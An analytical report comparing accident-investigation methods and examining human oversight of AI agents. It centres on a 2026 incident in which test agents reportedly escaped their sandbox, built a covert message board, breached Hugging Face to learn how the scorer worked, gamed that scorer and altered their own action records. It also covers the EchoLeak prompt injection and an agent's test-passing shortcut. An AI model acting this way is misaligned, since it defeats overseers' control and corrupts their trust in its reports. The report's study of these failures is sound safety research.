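In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies rely on users to keep agents safe without giving users the means to do so. For example, when OpenAI launched an agent in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh compared such promises with evidence from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were checking how well coding agents did ordinary research tasks.

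Passi and Singh found that an agent needs closer supervision than older kinds of automation because its user hands over more. Someone using a navigation app delegates one action, finding a route, while someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates the judgement about how to reach it. Passi and Singh call this "delegated discretion", and it means that checking the result is not enough.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they read the record of the agent's actions.

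Reading through the record can take more time than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a quiz question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two cities, and a user would have had to read every message to check how the agents reached it.

Passi and Singh say that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, a clear view of what it is doing, control over it and the chance to intervene in time. Builders mostly provide the chance to intervene and some control, through pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to make than a readable account of an agent's work. But a pause button is little help to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh's conditions overlap with the four at the start of this report but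 leave out the overseer's fitness and motivation. Their scheme therefore has no obvious place for an overseer who had everything necessary but made no effort to check.

Kroll and colleagues warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", a term coined by Madeleine Clare Elish for people who absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. They give the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot and is blamed when it recommends a dangerous combination of medicines. They also apply the term to the Uber operator in Tempe, though it fits her only partly, since she could have seen the danger by looking at the road.

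All six of Passi and Singh's recommendations are for builders and for the organisations that deploy agents. They recommend, for instance, that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent and give that person time, training and authority. The recommendations are a strong answer to the fourth comparison question, who is told to act. But *The Oversight Fallacy* studies work in one laboratory, and the shortcut with the fruit fly hurt nobody. The study shows why an overseer might miss an agent's mistake, but not how often such misses explain real accidents.

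### Ten weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents got out of their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The people overseeing them were experts at OpenAI, which had built the agents, so they had far more knowledge and control than an ordinary user.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes what its staff knew and did:

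| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the shared service fail. Responders found that it had been compromised and took it offline |
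| 5–6 July | Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

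*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the sighting in late May "a doozy". OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The advice of 27 June may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. ExploitGym rewards agents for attacking software, so the on-call staff could have taken signs of an attack as evidence that the test was working. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not report what the staff believed, what instructions they had, what they would have lost by stopping, or whether they thought they had the power to stop. OpenAI criticises nobody, but it describes the overseers' decision without explaining it, the same weakness Hochstein found in Google Cloud's report on its 2025 outage.

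The split in knowledge is easier to understand. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) points out that each team saw the agents' activity as a different kind of problem. A researcher reading a transcript could see odd behaviour by a model, a security tool could register suspicious use of passwords, and an engineer looking after the shared service could see that it had stopped working. None of these views was wrong, but nobody was responsible for combining them. The hospital in the pharmacy case had the same gap between its safety committee and its executives.

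OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July after repairing the shared service, but it had not dealt with the agents' habit of using the service to communicate. Agents soon set up a new message board. Singh compares the restart with the "normalization of deviance" that the sociologist Diane Vaughan found at NASA before the Challenger disaster, in which engineers repeatedly judged a known fault to be tolerable until it seemed normal.

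The comparison may fit the on-call staff, who knew about the message board and let the test continue. It fits the restart less well, because people can only get used to a deviation they know about, and the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. Their mistake looks more like the one at Moerdijk, where managers and operators relied on an outdated picture of the plant. A company needs somebody willing to say no when its staff have grown used to warnings, but it needs better reporting first if the warnings never reach them.

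### Would an alarm have been enough?

OpenAI has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Before agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had used it mainly on models helping its own programmers, and it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the version it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

That estimate comes from a test run after the event, when the designers knew what they were looking for. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. One had already gone off at OpenAI on 27 June, and the test continued after responders correctly traced the alarm to the agents.

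The new rules about stopping may therefore matter more than the monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule would have stopped the test on 27 June, because the alert was real. The company is also working on software that automatically ends a test if nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI also plans to "clarify decision rights", which covers who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. This implies that these powers were not clear enough before, but OpenAI has not described how they were divided or said who will hold them. Singh would let the safety team refuse a restart, and would make the company record its reasons for any restart that goes ahead, so that later investigators could at least find out why it had seemed reasonable.

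### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Journalists and analysts blamed different things after reading the same report. Forlini (2026) put the AI in the headline, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) led with the company, and *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS Research, 2026) led with the company's response to the warnings.

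Singh objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it blames the breach on the agents' autonomy. OpenAI had given the agents a hard task and a lot of freedom in how to do it. He argues that the company was responsible for setting and enforcing limits, even if nobody foresaw what the agents would do. Talk of rogue agents draws attention away from those limits and from the people who decided to carry on.

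In a good counterexample, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents. According to their summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Forlini reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

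METR and Redwood also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to get the answers to the test. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and they needed the scorer to accept those answers. Some agents altered the records of their own actions. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for any of this, and most software with the same access would not have done it, so the agents' behaviour should be counted among the causes.

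The models' tendencies also need a separate remedy. If OpenAI had fixed its alerts but not the models, the same tendencies could have caused trouble elsewhere, under overseers with less expertise.

OpenAI gives a slightly different motive, saying that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. The right fix depends on the motive. If the agents were looking for answers to problems they could not solve, removing the unsolvable problems should help a lot. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, OpenAI would have to make the scorer harder to fool and train its models not to hide what they have done.

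### What made the models behave that way

OpenAI examines the causes of its models' behaviour more thoroughly than the causes of its staff's decisions. It found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for exploring off-limits parts of their environment. Such exploration became more common during one of the main model's training runs. CyberScoop highlights OpenAI's statement that it had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

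The test made matters worse. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved problems were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join in. The company had switched off some safeguards to find out the most the models could do. When it later tried the models with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. Those experiments are preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but they suggest that the instructions and software around the models mattered a great deal.

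Willison (2026), a software developer, suspected in early August that the key to the incident was that the trouble had begun during the training of a new model. OpenAI's report offers some support for this. It says the model that drove the attack was trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels like the message board.

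If so, the inaction in late May left a weakness open and also allowed training to keep rewarding the behaviour that the internal team had just seen. The company's decisions shaped the model, which then defeated the company's controls. A chain of events running from the model to the breach would leave out the company's influence on the model.

Singh is right that "going rogue" explains very little. But a review that covered only alerts, teams and restarts would not explain why the agents behaved as they did. Investigators can also stop too early at "the model was misaligned", just as they did at "the operator was complacent". They have to ask the second comparison question about both the overseers and the agents.

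### The reviews compared

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which causes are listed? | Unsolvable problems, persistent models, messages between agents, weak isolation and missing monitoring | The agents' motives, collaboration and concealment | Knowledge split between teams, a restart after a narrow repair, and the agents' freedom to choose their methods |
| Is the overseers' conduct explained? | No, only described | No, since the study concentrates on the agents | Partly, through what each team could see |
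| Which cause is ranked first? | None formally | None, since the study does not cover the company's decisions | None formally, but OpenAI's responsibility comes before the agents' autonomy |
| Who is told to act? | OpenAI | Planned remedies were outside the agreed scope | OpenAI, and whoever sets the terms for outside evaluators |

None of the three reviews blames an individual overseer, which is an improvement on blaming "user error". The on-call staff of 27 June are anonymous, and nobody has called them careless. But nobody has explained their conduct either, so a reader who wants a culprit could easily blame them.

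OpenAI may publish more on this, because the company says it is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. Forlini notes that the report leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI included clear limits in its instructions, as Replit's customer had tried to do, or didn't mention limits.

According to Forlini, Hugging Face's account is shorter than OpenAI's but contains more technical evidence, including lines of code. It can show what the agents did once they reached Hugging Face, but only OpenAI can explain why the tests were still running.

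### A list of the agent's mistakes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer investigators a more systematic way to look for causes. They sort causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from the way developers built the agent. They include its training data, the feedback it received, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
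- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular task or setting, such as a vague request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page that contains hidden hostile instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Ezell and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to add a payment service to a website. It might overlook code that already exists (observation), or not recognise that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer one is available (decision), or forget to deal with failed payments (action). They use the categories to generate possible explanations, and do not claim that agents have minds like ours. They see cognitive errors as the result of the other two kinds of factor.

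The most useful part of the framework is its lists of the evidence needed to test each group of factors. Its worked example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information shows that Copilot's scaffolding let the email through, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a genuine request or recognised them as hostile and followed them anyway. Investigators would need logs, the model's written reasoning and a history of changes to the software to settle that.

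They would also need the logs to still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days. That limit would have been too short for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI connected its agents with the breach on 20 July, more than two months after the first message on the board on 12 May. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs longer when agents work in riskier settings.

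### Where would the overseer's workload go?

The appendix to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists 46 factors, none of which concerns the workload of the person overseeing the agent or the incentives of that person's employer. The list includes "time limits" and failure to notice relevant information, but both factors apply to the agent, not to the person overseeing it.

The omission is surprising because Ezell and colleagues were inspired by methods that do cover organisations. They describe HFACS, the classification scheme that Stanton also tried on the Tempe crash, including its levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. Their own scheme leaves out these levels and starts with the design of the agent.

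In the pharmacy case, the framework would help an investigator find out why the AI system drafted a tenfold overdose. The source note might have been ambiguous, or the training data might have contained few examples of the drug. At a stretch, the disabled dose alert could count as ineffective scaffolding. But the framework has no category for the two-minute checks, the missing second checker or the note hidden from the pharmacist.

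The framework also covers only part of the Hugging Face incident. It has categories for rewarding the wrong behaviour in training, for problems an agent cannot solve with its tools, and for poor choices by the agents. It has none for the advice of 27 June, the leaders who did not know about the message board, or the restart. EchoLeak could not have revealed this gap, because no overseer had a chance to step in in that case.

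Ezell and colleagues say that their list is incomplete and that investigators should be able to add to it. The list works well for their main purpose, which was to work out what technical information developers should keep and share. But investigators may treat it as a full set of causes. The studies of automated vehicles showed how strongly categories chosen in advance can influence the conclusions, and an investigator with 46 categories for the agent's faults and none for the employer's will probably find faults in the agent. Investigators could avoid this by using the framework for the agent and CAST for the people around it.

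### Can STAMP describe a system that learns?

STAMP can already account for workload and incentives, because its control structure includes managers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STAMP's forward-looking method, STPA, to an imaginary AI company whose agent might leak the company's secrets. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the system down. They are under competitive pressure and believe that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. In another, the designers have wrongly assumed that the agent will use a tool only for its proper purpose.

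Mylius published this ten months before the breach of Hugging Face. The resemblance is impressive, but a method that produces many possible failures is likely to include some that later happen. The resemblance is also incomplete, because OpenAI has released no evidence that commercial pressure affected its decisions in June or July.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) turns the same method into prompts for people who run AI systems. The prompts suggest how people could lose control at each part of a control loop. The paper demonstrates them on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats.

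The framework covers one simple control structure and leaves systems with several agents, or with no single controller, for later work. It also does not address alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. It would therefore miss much of what was unusual about the Hugging Face incident, in which more than a thousand agents communicated and some of their worst behaviour had been reinforced by training.

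Kroll and colleagues ask whether STAMP's tools must change for systems that learn from data. The question also applies to agents, because an analyst who can list what a model is supposed to do still cannot look up what it will do.

Analysts may be able to solve part of this problem within STAMP by treating training as another control loop, in which the developers are the controllers, rewards are their control actions, and evidence about the model's behaviour is their feedback. OpenAI's findings fit this pattern quite well. Rewarding a model for cheating is an unsafe control action, and the company lacked feedback because it did not systematically check the models' reasoning for cheating until after the breach.

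Agents can also change the control structure. A diagram of OpenAI's tests drawn in April would have shown separate agents, each working on its own problem, with no connection between them. The agents created that connection themselves. Investigators using CAST can add it to the diagram afterwards, but analysts using STPA have to anticipate it.

The central question in CAST is why an action made sense at the time. Investigators can ask an engineer this in an interview, but for an agent they have to rely on its written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always match how a model reached its decision. Passi and Singh go further and call it potentially harmful to ask an agent to explain itself afterwards. The Hugging Face incident is somewhat more encouraging, because the models wrote openly about deceiving the scorer while they were doing it. Reasoning recorded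 during the work is probably better evidence than an explanation produced later.

Kroll and colleagues worry that translating social and ethical harms into engineering terms could strip out much of what makes them harmful. They also think that alignment improves one component but cannot make a whole system safe. OpenAI's experience in June supports this view, since a team with clear authority to stop the test could have prevented the breach however badly the models behaved. It also suggests that analysts should not treat a model like any other component, because few components get better at defeating the controls around them while engineers decide whether to intervene.

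All this work is either a framework or an exercise on an imaginary system. Nobody appears to have published a completed CAST or AcciMap investigation of a real failure by an AI agent. Investigators applying CAST to the Hugging Face incident would start their interviews with the staff on call on 27 June, asking what they thought the alert meant and whom they would have had to persuade to stop the test.

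## Is there measured evidence that the choice of method changes findings and remedies?

Researchers have compared systemic methods on the same accident several times, though apparently never on a failure by an AI agent. The comparisons suggest that the choice of method affects which causes and remedies an analyst records. They provide much weaker evidence that the extra causes are real, and they do not show whether the remedies prevent accidents.

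### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, 30 investigators could receive the same logs, interviews and staffing records from the pharmacy overdose and be assigned a method at random. Ten would use CAST, ten AcciMap and ten an ordinary root cause analysis. They would work alone and for the same number of hours, because someone with more time will probably find more causes whatever the method. Judges who did not know which method each investigator had used would then count the causes at each level and note who would have to act on each report's recommendations.

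The test should use more than one investigator per method, because otherwise a difference between two reports could come from the people who wrote them. It should also let investigators ask for more evidence, since systemic methods are supposed to prompt better questions and a fixed file can't be used to test that. If the accident were invented, the testers would know what had really happened. They could decide in advance that the executives had cut the second checker because they believed the alert was on, then see which investigators discovered this.

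No published study appears to meet all these conditions. Neither Stanton's eight-method study of the Tempe crash nor the comparison of CAST with typical root cause analysis in surgery had separate teams working from the same file.

### One accident, several methods

*Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) compared AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS, which sorts failures into fixed categories. It applied all three to the Mangatepopo tragedy in New Zealand, in which seven people from a student group drowned, and found significant differences between the results. It recommended a modified AcciMap with a list of failure types for each industry.

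The result was different for a British derailment. In February 2007 an express train came off the rails at a faulty set of points near Grayrigg, in Cumbria, and one passenger died. Five days earlier, the manager of that section of track had forgotten to inspect the points. A brief report could have stopped there, but the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) also found that he had volunteered to do the routine check and had combined it with his own supervisory inspection, partly because there were too few staff and access to the track was restricted. A review meeting the next day missed the omission, and the records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

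Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment with AcciMap, STAMP and an Australian model based on the Swiss cheese model. They concluded that all three applied systems thinking and that the Swiss cheese model was still a viable tool, although critics say it treats accidents as a simple chain of events. The Australian model's chart showed many local conditions and weak safeguards but only a few individual actions. It linked many of the weak safeguards to how Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, managed maintenance.

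All three analyses used the RAIB's report, which already explained why the manager had missed the inspection. The study therefore shows that three quite different methods can organise the findings of a good investigation, but not what any of them would have added to a poor one. Underwood did two of the analyses and Waterson did the AcciMap, so some of the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. They left recommendations out of the study, so they did not compare remedies.

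Waterson left the AcciMap's national government row blank because the RAIB's report contained nothing to put there. This adds to Igene's evidence that analysts need not fill every row.

Analysts who apply a method after an official investigation may also have an unfair advantage. *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies applied in serious injury* (Porter, Dabkowski and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison based on a 2012 pipe rupture at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The researchers who made the comparison judged STAMP more useful than AcciMap or FRAM for producing recommendations. But the official investigation had used AcciMap, and the researchers applied STAMP and FRAM afterwards, so their STAMP analysis could start from causes that the first investigators had to discover.

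### Thirty-six recommendations or ten

The clearest figures on remedies come from a level crossing accident in Bangladesh. On 29 December 2014 a passenger train hit a van at a crossing inside a container depot in Kamalapur, killing six passengers and injuring more than 20. Solid walls blocked the view between the train and the van. The crossing had no proper barriers and its warning light did not work. A guard signalled to the van driver to stop, but the driver sped up and moved into the wrong lane to get across first.

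Hamim, Hasanat-E-Rabbi and colleagues (2022), in *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation*, analysed the collision with CAST, AcciMap and the Perceptual Cycle Model, the psychological model that Banks and colleagues used for the Tesla crash. They then wrote recommendations from each analysis. Sorting their list by level gives these totals:

| Method | Six upper levels | Bottom two levels (road users and equipment) | Total |
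|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| AcciMap | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Perceptual Cycle Model | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The three methods produced the same number of remedies for road users and equipment. They differed only in the number of remedies for companies, regulators and ministries. The CAST analysis also produced 19 of the 24 AcciMap recommendations. CAST's additions were mostly about feedback, which analysts check when they work through its list of control flaws. Fourteen of its 36 recommendations concern information that somebody should have received.

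As with Stanton's recommendations for Tempe, the totals exaggerate the number of ideas. The three methods together produced 44 different recommendations, but nine of those concern illegal vehicle modifications, such as the van's strengthened bumper, which made the accident worse. Those nine address the same problem by having different bodies legislate, monitor, punish, campaign or pass on information.

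The Perceptual Cycle Model gave the best account of the people involved. In its account, the van driver saw the train late, thought he had time and took the missing road divider as a chance to use the other lane. The guard, who came closest to overseeing the crossing, assumed that drivers would look for trains themselves and signalled too late. Yet two of the three recommendations that came only from this model targeted drivers, through better training and punishment for using the wrong lane. The third was to replace the solid walls with see-through fences.

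This matters for the four comparison questions because a method can explain a person's conduct well while much of the advice it produces is still aimed at that person. Investigators who want someone more powerful to act need a method that also makes them examine the people higher up.

The Bangladeshi study has an advantage over most comparisons because two of its authors had interviewed witnesses for the original investigation. But one team did all three analyses, and they covered a single accident. The team was also arguing that the methods work best together, which gave it a reason to notice what each one added.

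### Do different analysts reach the same findings?

A difference between two methods means little if people using the same method also disagree about an accident. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, which capsized in 2014 with the loss of 304 lives. Two of the analyses used AcciMap and two used STAMP. The two STAMP analyses shared 65 per cent of their causes and the two AcciMap analyses shared 38 per cent, but the overlap between the methods was only 8 per cent.

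The choice of method may change the findings less than an overlap of 8 per cent suggests. Some of the gap probably comes from the units each method uses, since STAMP lists flaws in control and an AcciMap lists events and decisions. The analysts may also have read different documents. *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) lists two AcciMaps of the *Sewol*, probably the same two, which drew on reports from different Korean authorities. One has 28 factors and the other 29, so two maps of almost equal length can still differ in most of their contents.

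The remedies differed too. Filho and colleagues found that the STAMP studies made a wider range of recommendations across several levels, while the AcciMap studies tended to make recommendations about the system as a whole. In an earlier conference version of the comparison, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) found that each study's recommendations reflected its analyst's focus and knowledge. They reported overlaps of 61 and 31 per cent in that version, which suggests that even deciding whether two causes match takes some judgement.

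*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a much larger experiment. Thirty safety professionals in Queensland, Australia, analysed the Tempe crash with AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that attaches causes to a network of tasks, and repeated the exercise four weeks later. The researchers supplied the causes for the participants to sort. For AcciMap, participants placed 37 causes on eight levels and drew the arrows linking them. For CAST, they matched 17 causes to the links in a ready-made control structure and classified each as a type of control or feedback failure.

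The researchers compared the analyses choice by choice. A hit (H) is a choice that appears in both analyses, and a correct rejection (C) is an option that neither includes. A miss (M) or a false alarm (F) appears in only one of them. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines the four counts:

(H × C − F × M) ÷ √((H + F) × (H + M) × (C + F) × (C + M))

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and 0.8 counts as strong.

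| Comparison | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same analyst after four weeks (30 people, mean) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Different analysts (10 people, median) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

CAST had the highest agreement between analysts, but none of the methods came near 0.8. The arrows were the least reliable part of the AcciMap. One analyst's arrows typically matched only 27 per cent of another's, and analysts reproduced only 36 per cent of their own arrows a month later. They agreed more often on which level each cause belonged to, matching each other 57 per cent of the time, compared with about one time in eight for random placement. Poor agreement on the arrows is a serious problem because they show which factors the analyst thinks caused which.

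CAST may have scored higher partly because of how the exercise was designed. Its users had fewer causes to sort and did not have to draw the control structure, which the researchers acknowledge would have lowered reliability. The analysts also apparently always used CAST after AcciMap, when they knew the crash better. Familiarity cannot fully explain CAST's lead, though, because they used AcciNet last and it scored about as low as AcciMap. The exercise, like Stanton's CAST analysis, also left out the questions about the operator's own view.

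The experiment shows that people disagree about how causes fit together even when they are given the causes. It cannot show whether a method changes which causes people find, because participants did not have to find any.

Agreement would not make an analysis correct either. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, used the same procedure to compare participants' analyses with an expert's. All three methods gave moderate results, which the researchers considered unsatisfactory. But a low score may not always be the participant's fault, because an expert can be wrong. Stanton's AcciMap of Tempe, for example, contained factual errors.

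Longer training may help. For its trial in three English police areas, the RAC Foundation had investigators trained in AcciMap in two sessions about two months apart, with practice on real collisions in between. Their typical agreement with an expert, and with their own earlier work, was above 0.8. However, the expert was their trainer, and the group had discussed and corrected its work together. The result shows that a small team can learn to draw maps as its teacher does. That would be useful to an investigation agency, but it is not evidence that the maps are accurate.

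Set against the conditions for a fair test, the main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Same evidence for each method? | Several analysts for each method? | Did analysts choose the causes? | Did it compare remedies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwood and Waterson | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hamim and colleagues | Mostly | No, one team | Yes | Yes |
| Filho and colleagues | Probably not | Two studies each | Yes | Yes |
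| *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The researchers disagree about which method is best. Salmon and colleagues preferred a modified AcciMap, Filho and colleagues preferred a structured method such as STAMP, and Hamim and colleagues would use three methods together. A hospital choosing between CAST and AcciMap could find a published study in favour of either.

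### How high do the causes go?

A 2019 review by Hulme and colleagues counted the causes identified in published accident analyses. It covered 73 articles that applied AcciMap, HFACS, STAMP or FRAM. AcciMaps with the standard six levels averaged 13.4 factors at the level for physical processes and people's actions, and 3.2 at the level for government. Most of the control flaws identified in CAST analyses were also at the lower levels.

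The same was true of HFACS. In studies covering 4,456 accidents, analysts recorded a skill-based error, such as a slip in a practised task, in 53.5 per cent of accidents and a problem with organisational climate in only 8.9 per cent. Most of the HFACS studies used a version with no level above the organisation, so an analyst who suspected a weak regulator had no category for recording it.

So systemic methods do not automatically move attention to the top of a system. Hulme and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect the information available to analysts more than the real causes of accidents. For example, an official report may have pages on what the crew did but only a paragraph on the ministry. Another, simpler explanation could be that more things happen near an accident than in a government department, so a fair count would not necessarily find the same number of factors at each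 level.

Official reports in other industries show a similar pattern. Henriqson and Trancoso used AcciMaps to plot the causes given in 16 oil and gas investigation reports. Of the 589 factors, 55 per cent were at operational levels, 37 per cent in the company and 8 per cent among regulators and government. Porter and colleagues report that researchers in construction applied AcciMap to 100 reports from five Australian companies and found that the reports concentrated on human error and decision-making.

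Henriqson and Trancoso conclude that how systemic an investigation is depends on the investigating board's independence and its method. That is plausible, but 16 reports are too few to separate the effects of the two. An independent board can choose a demanding method, and it may also have more power to question executives and less reason to protect them.

Investigators in the RAC Foundation's trial drew AcciMaps of 37 road collisions, and almost 60 per cent of the 1,656 factors they recorded were above the level of drivers, vehicles and roads. The total includes 593 protective factors, such as the law requiring seat belts, which might have made a collision less likely or less harmful. Among the 1,063 factors that contributed to collisions, the share was 49 per cent. About 30 per cent were at the level of regulators or above, compared with 8 per cent in the oil and gas reports.

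### Finding what you look for

The investigators in that trial were trained to identify people and organisations at every level, including the highest, then find the failures, and then write at least one recommendation for each failure. Some findings about government were therefore to be expected.

Some of the contributory factors they found are hard to connect with a particular collision. For example, Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates cars for safety, has no equivalent for motorcycles, and tyres do not have to have wear indicators. Both conditions also apply to thousands of journeys that end safely so, like the missing rule in the pharmacy map, neither counts as a cause without further evidence. The RAC Foundation's report acknowledges that for such higher-level factors "definitive proof of their influence is far harder to ascertain".

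Its director wrote that many of the recommendations would not have emerged without the systemic approach. The investigators had taken the collisions from closed police files, so somebody could easily have checked this claim by comparing the police's conclusions with the AcciMaps and counting what was new.

The same problem affects ordinary investigations. An investigator who thinks most accidents come from carelessness will ask the pharmacist about paying attention but never ask the safety committee about alerts. A list of human errors also reflects what the investigator looked for, and being shorter and more familiar doesn't make it more trustworthy than a list of organisational failures.

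People who choose CAST or AcciMap usually already believe that organisations cause accidents, so it is hard to tell how much of a systemic finding comes from the method and how much from the person. If the 30 investigators in the hospital test could pick their own method, the ten who picked CAST would probably write the most systemic reports even if they used no method at all. Randomly assigning different investigators to different methods would solve this problem, but researchers did not do this in any of these comparisons.

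Most of the comparisons also reuse facts that an official investigator collected. This may understate the differences between the methods, because the analysts could not use CAST's questions to interview witnesses. It may also overstate how powerful the methods are, because a finished report gives analysts company records and executives' testimony that they would otherwise have to ask for.

### From findings to fewer accidents

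The evidence that the choice of method changes findings is therefore moderate. The evidence that it changes recommendations is more limited and comes mainly from the comparisons of the Bangladeshi collision, the *Sewol* and the refinery. None of these comparisons checked whether anyone carried out the recommendations.

Recommendations may not be adopted, especially those at the top of the list. The railway could put a barrier across the road at Kamalapur within weeks, and anyone could check that it was there. Another CAST recommendation is that policy developments "need to be emphasized" to prevent illegal modifications, but it doesn't specify who should do this. If most of a method's extra recommendations are like the second one, 36 recommendations may be little more useful than ten.

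The comparisons also did not ask readers whom they blamed. A hospital board that reads about the hidden source note and the disabled alert may be less inclined to dismiss the pharmacist, or it may skim the organisational causes and stop at the pharmacist's name. An experiment could settle this cheaply by giving some readers the CAST finding and others the original incident form.

Commercial interests make independent measurement more important. Porter and colleagues screened 782 records for their review and included only five studies, one of which tested the situation awareness of car workers rather than investigating an accident. They then recommended a new method called SCALE. Incident Analytics, which developed the software for SCALE, paid for the review. Porter and colleagues report that organisations have used SCALE on more than 10,000 incidents, but give no figures on whether serious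 accidents became less common.

Comparing accident rates would be slow, because a single hospital might go years between tenfold overdoses. Researchers could instead randomly assign hospitals to use CAST or their usual root cause analysis. A year later, they could count the changes to screens, alerts and staffing levels, and check how many planted prescribing errors pharmacists caught in a test system.

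## Who is accountable, and who may investigate, when causes lie in the organisation?

Even if a hospital used CAST to learn exactly why its pharmacist approved the overdose, the patient's family would still want to know who was responsible. Critics of systemic analysis suspect that the family would never get an answer, because when a report lists causes on five levels, everyone involved can blame someone else.

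### Does responsibility shrink when more people share it?

The objection wrongly assumes that each person's responsibility shrinks as investigators name more people. Causes can't be divided the way an insurer divides a bill. If showing the source note would have prevented the overdose, and so would restoring the dose alert, then the vendor and the safety committee could each have prevented it alone, and neither failure matters less because of the other.

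It is harder to answer the practical objection that ten people who each contributed a little may all feel excused, and that perhaps none of them did anything bad enough to justify dismissal. Investigators can reduce this problem by stating the position of whoever made each decision. They can write "The executives cut the second checker without asking whether the alert was on", which identifies who is answerable, instead of "safety culture was inadequate".

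Putting all the responsibility on the overseer makes them what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that gives way to protect the people inside. The family would know whom to hold responsible, but the hospital's screen would still hide the source note.

### Can investigators judge managers fairly?

Hindsight can lead an investigator who knows about the overdose to misjudge the executives as easily as it can the pharmacist. In *Death By Uber 4*, an essay on the Tempe crash, Green criticises the NTSB for ranking the operator first among the causes, which he attributes to hindsight and a bias towards blaming the person nearest the harm. He prefers to ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the crash, which puts Uber and the pedestrian ahead of the operator.

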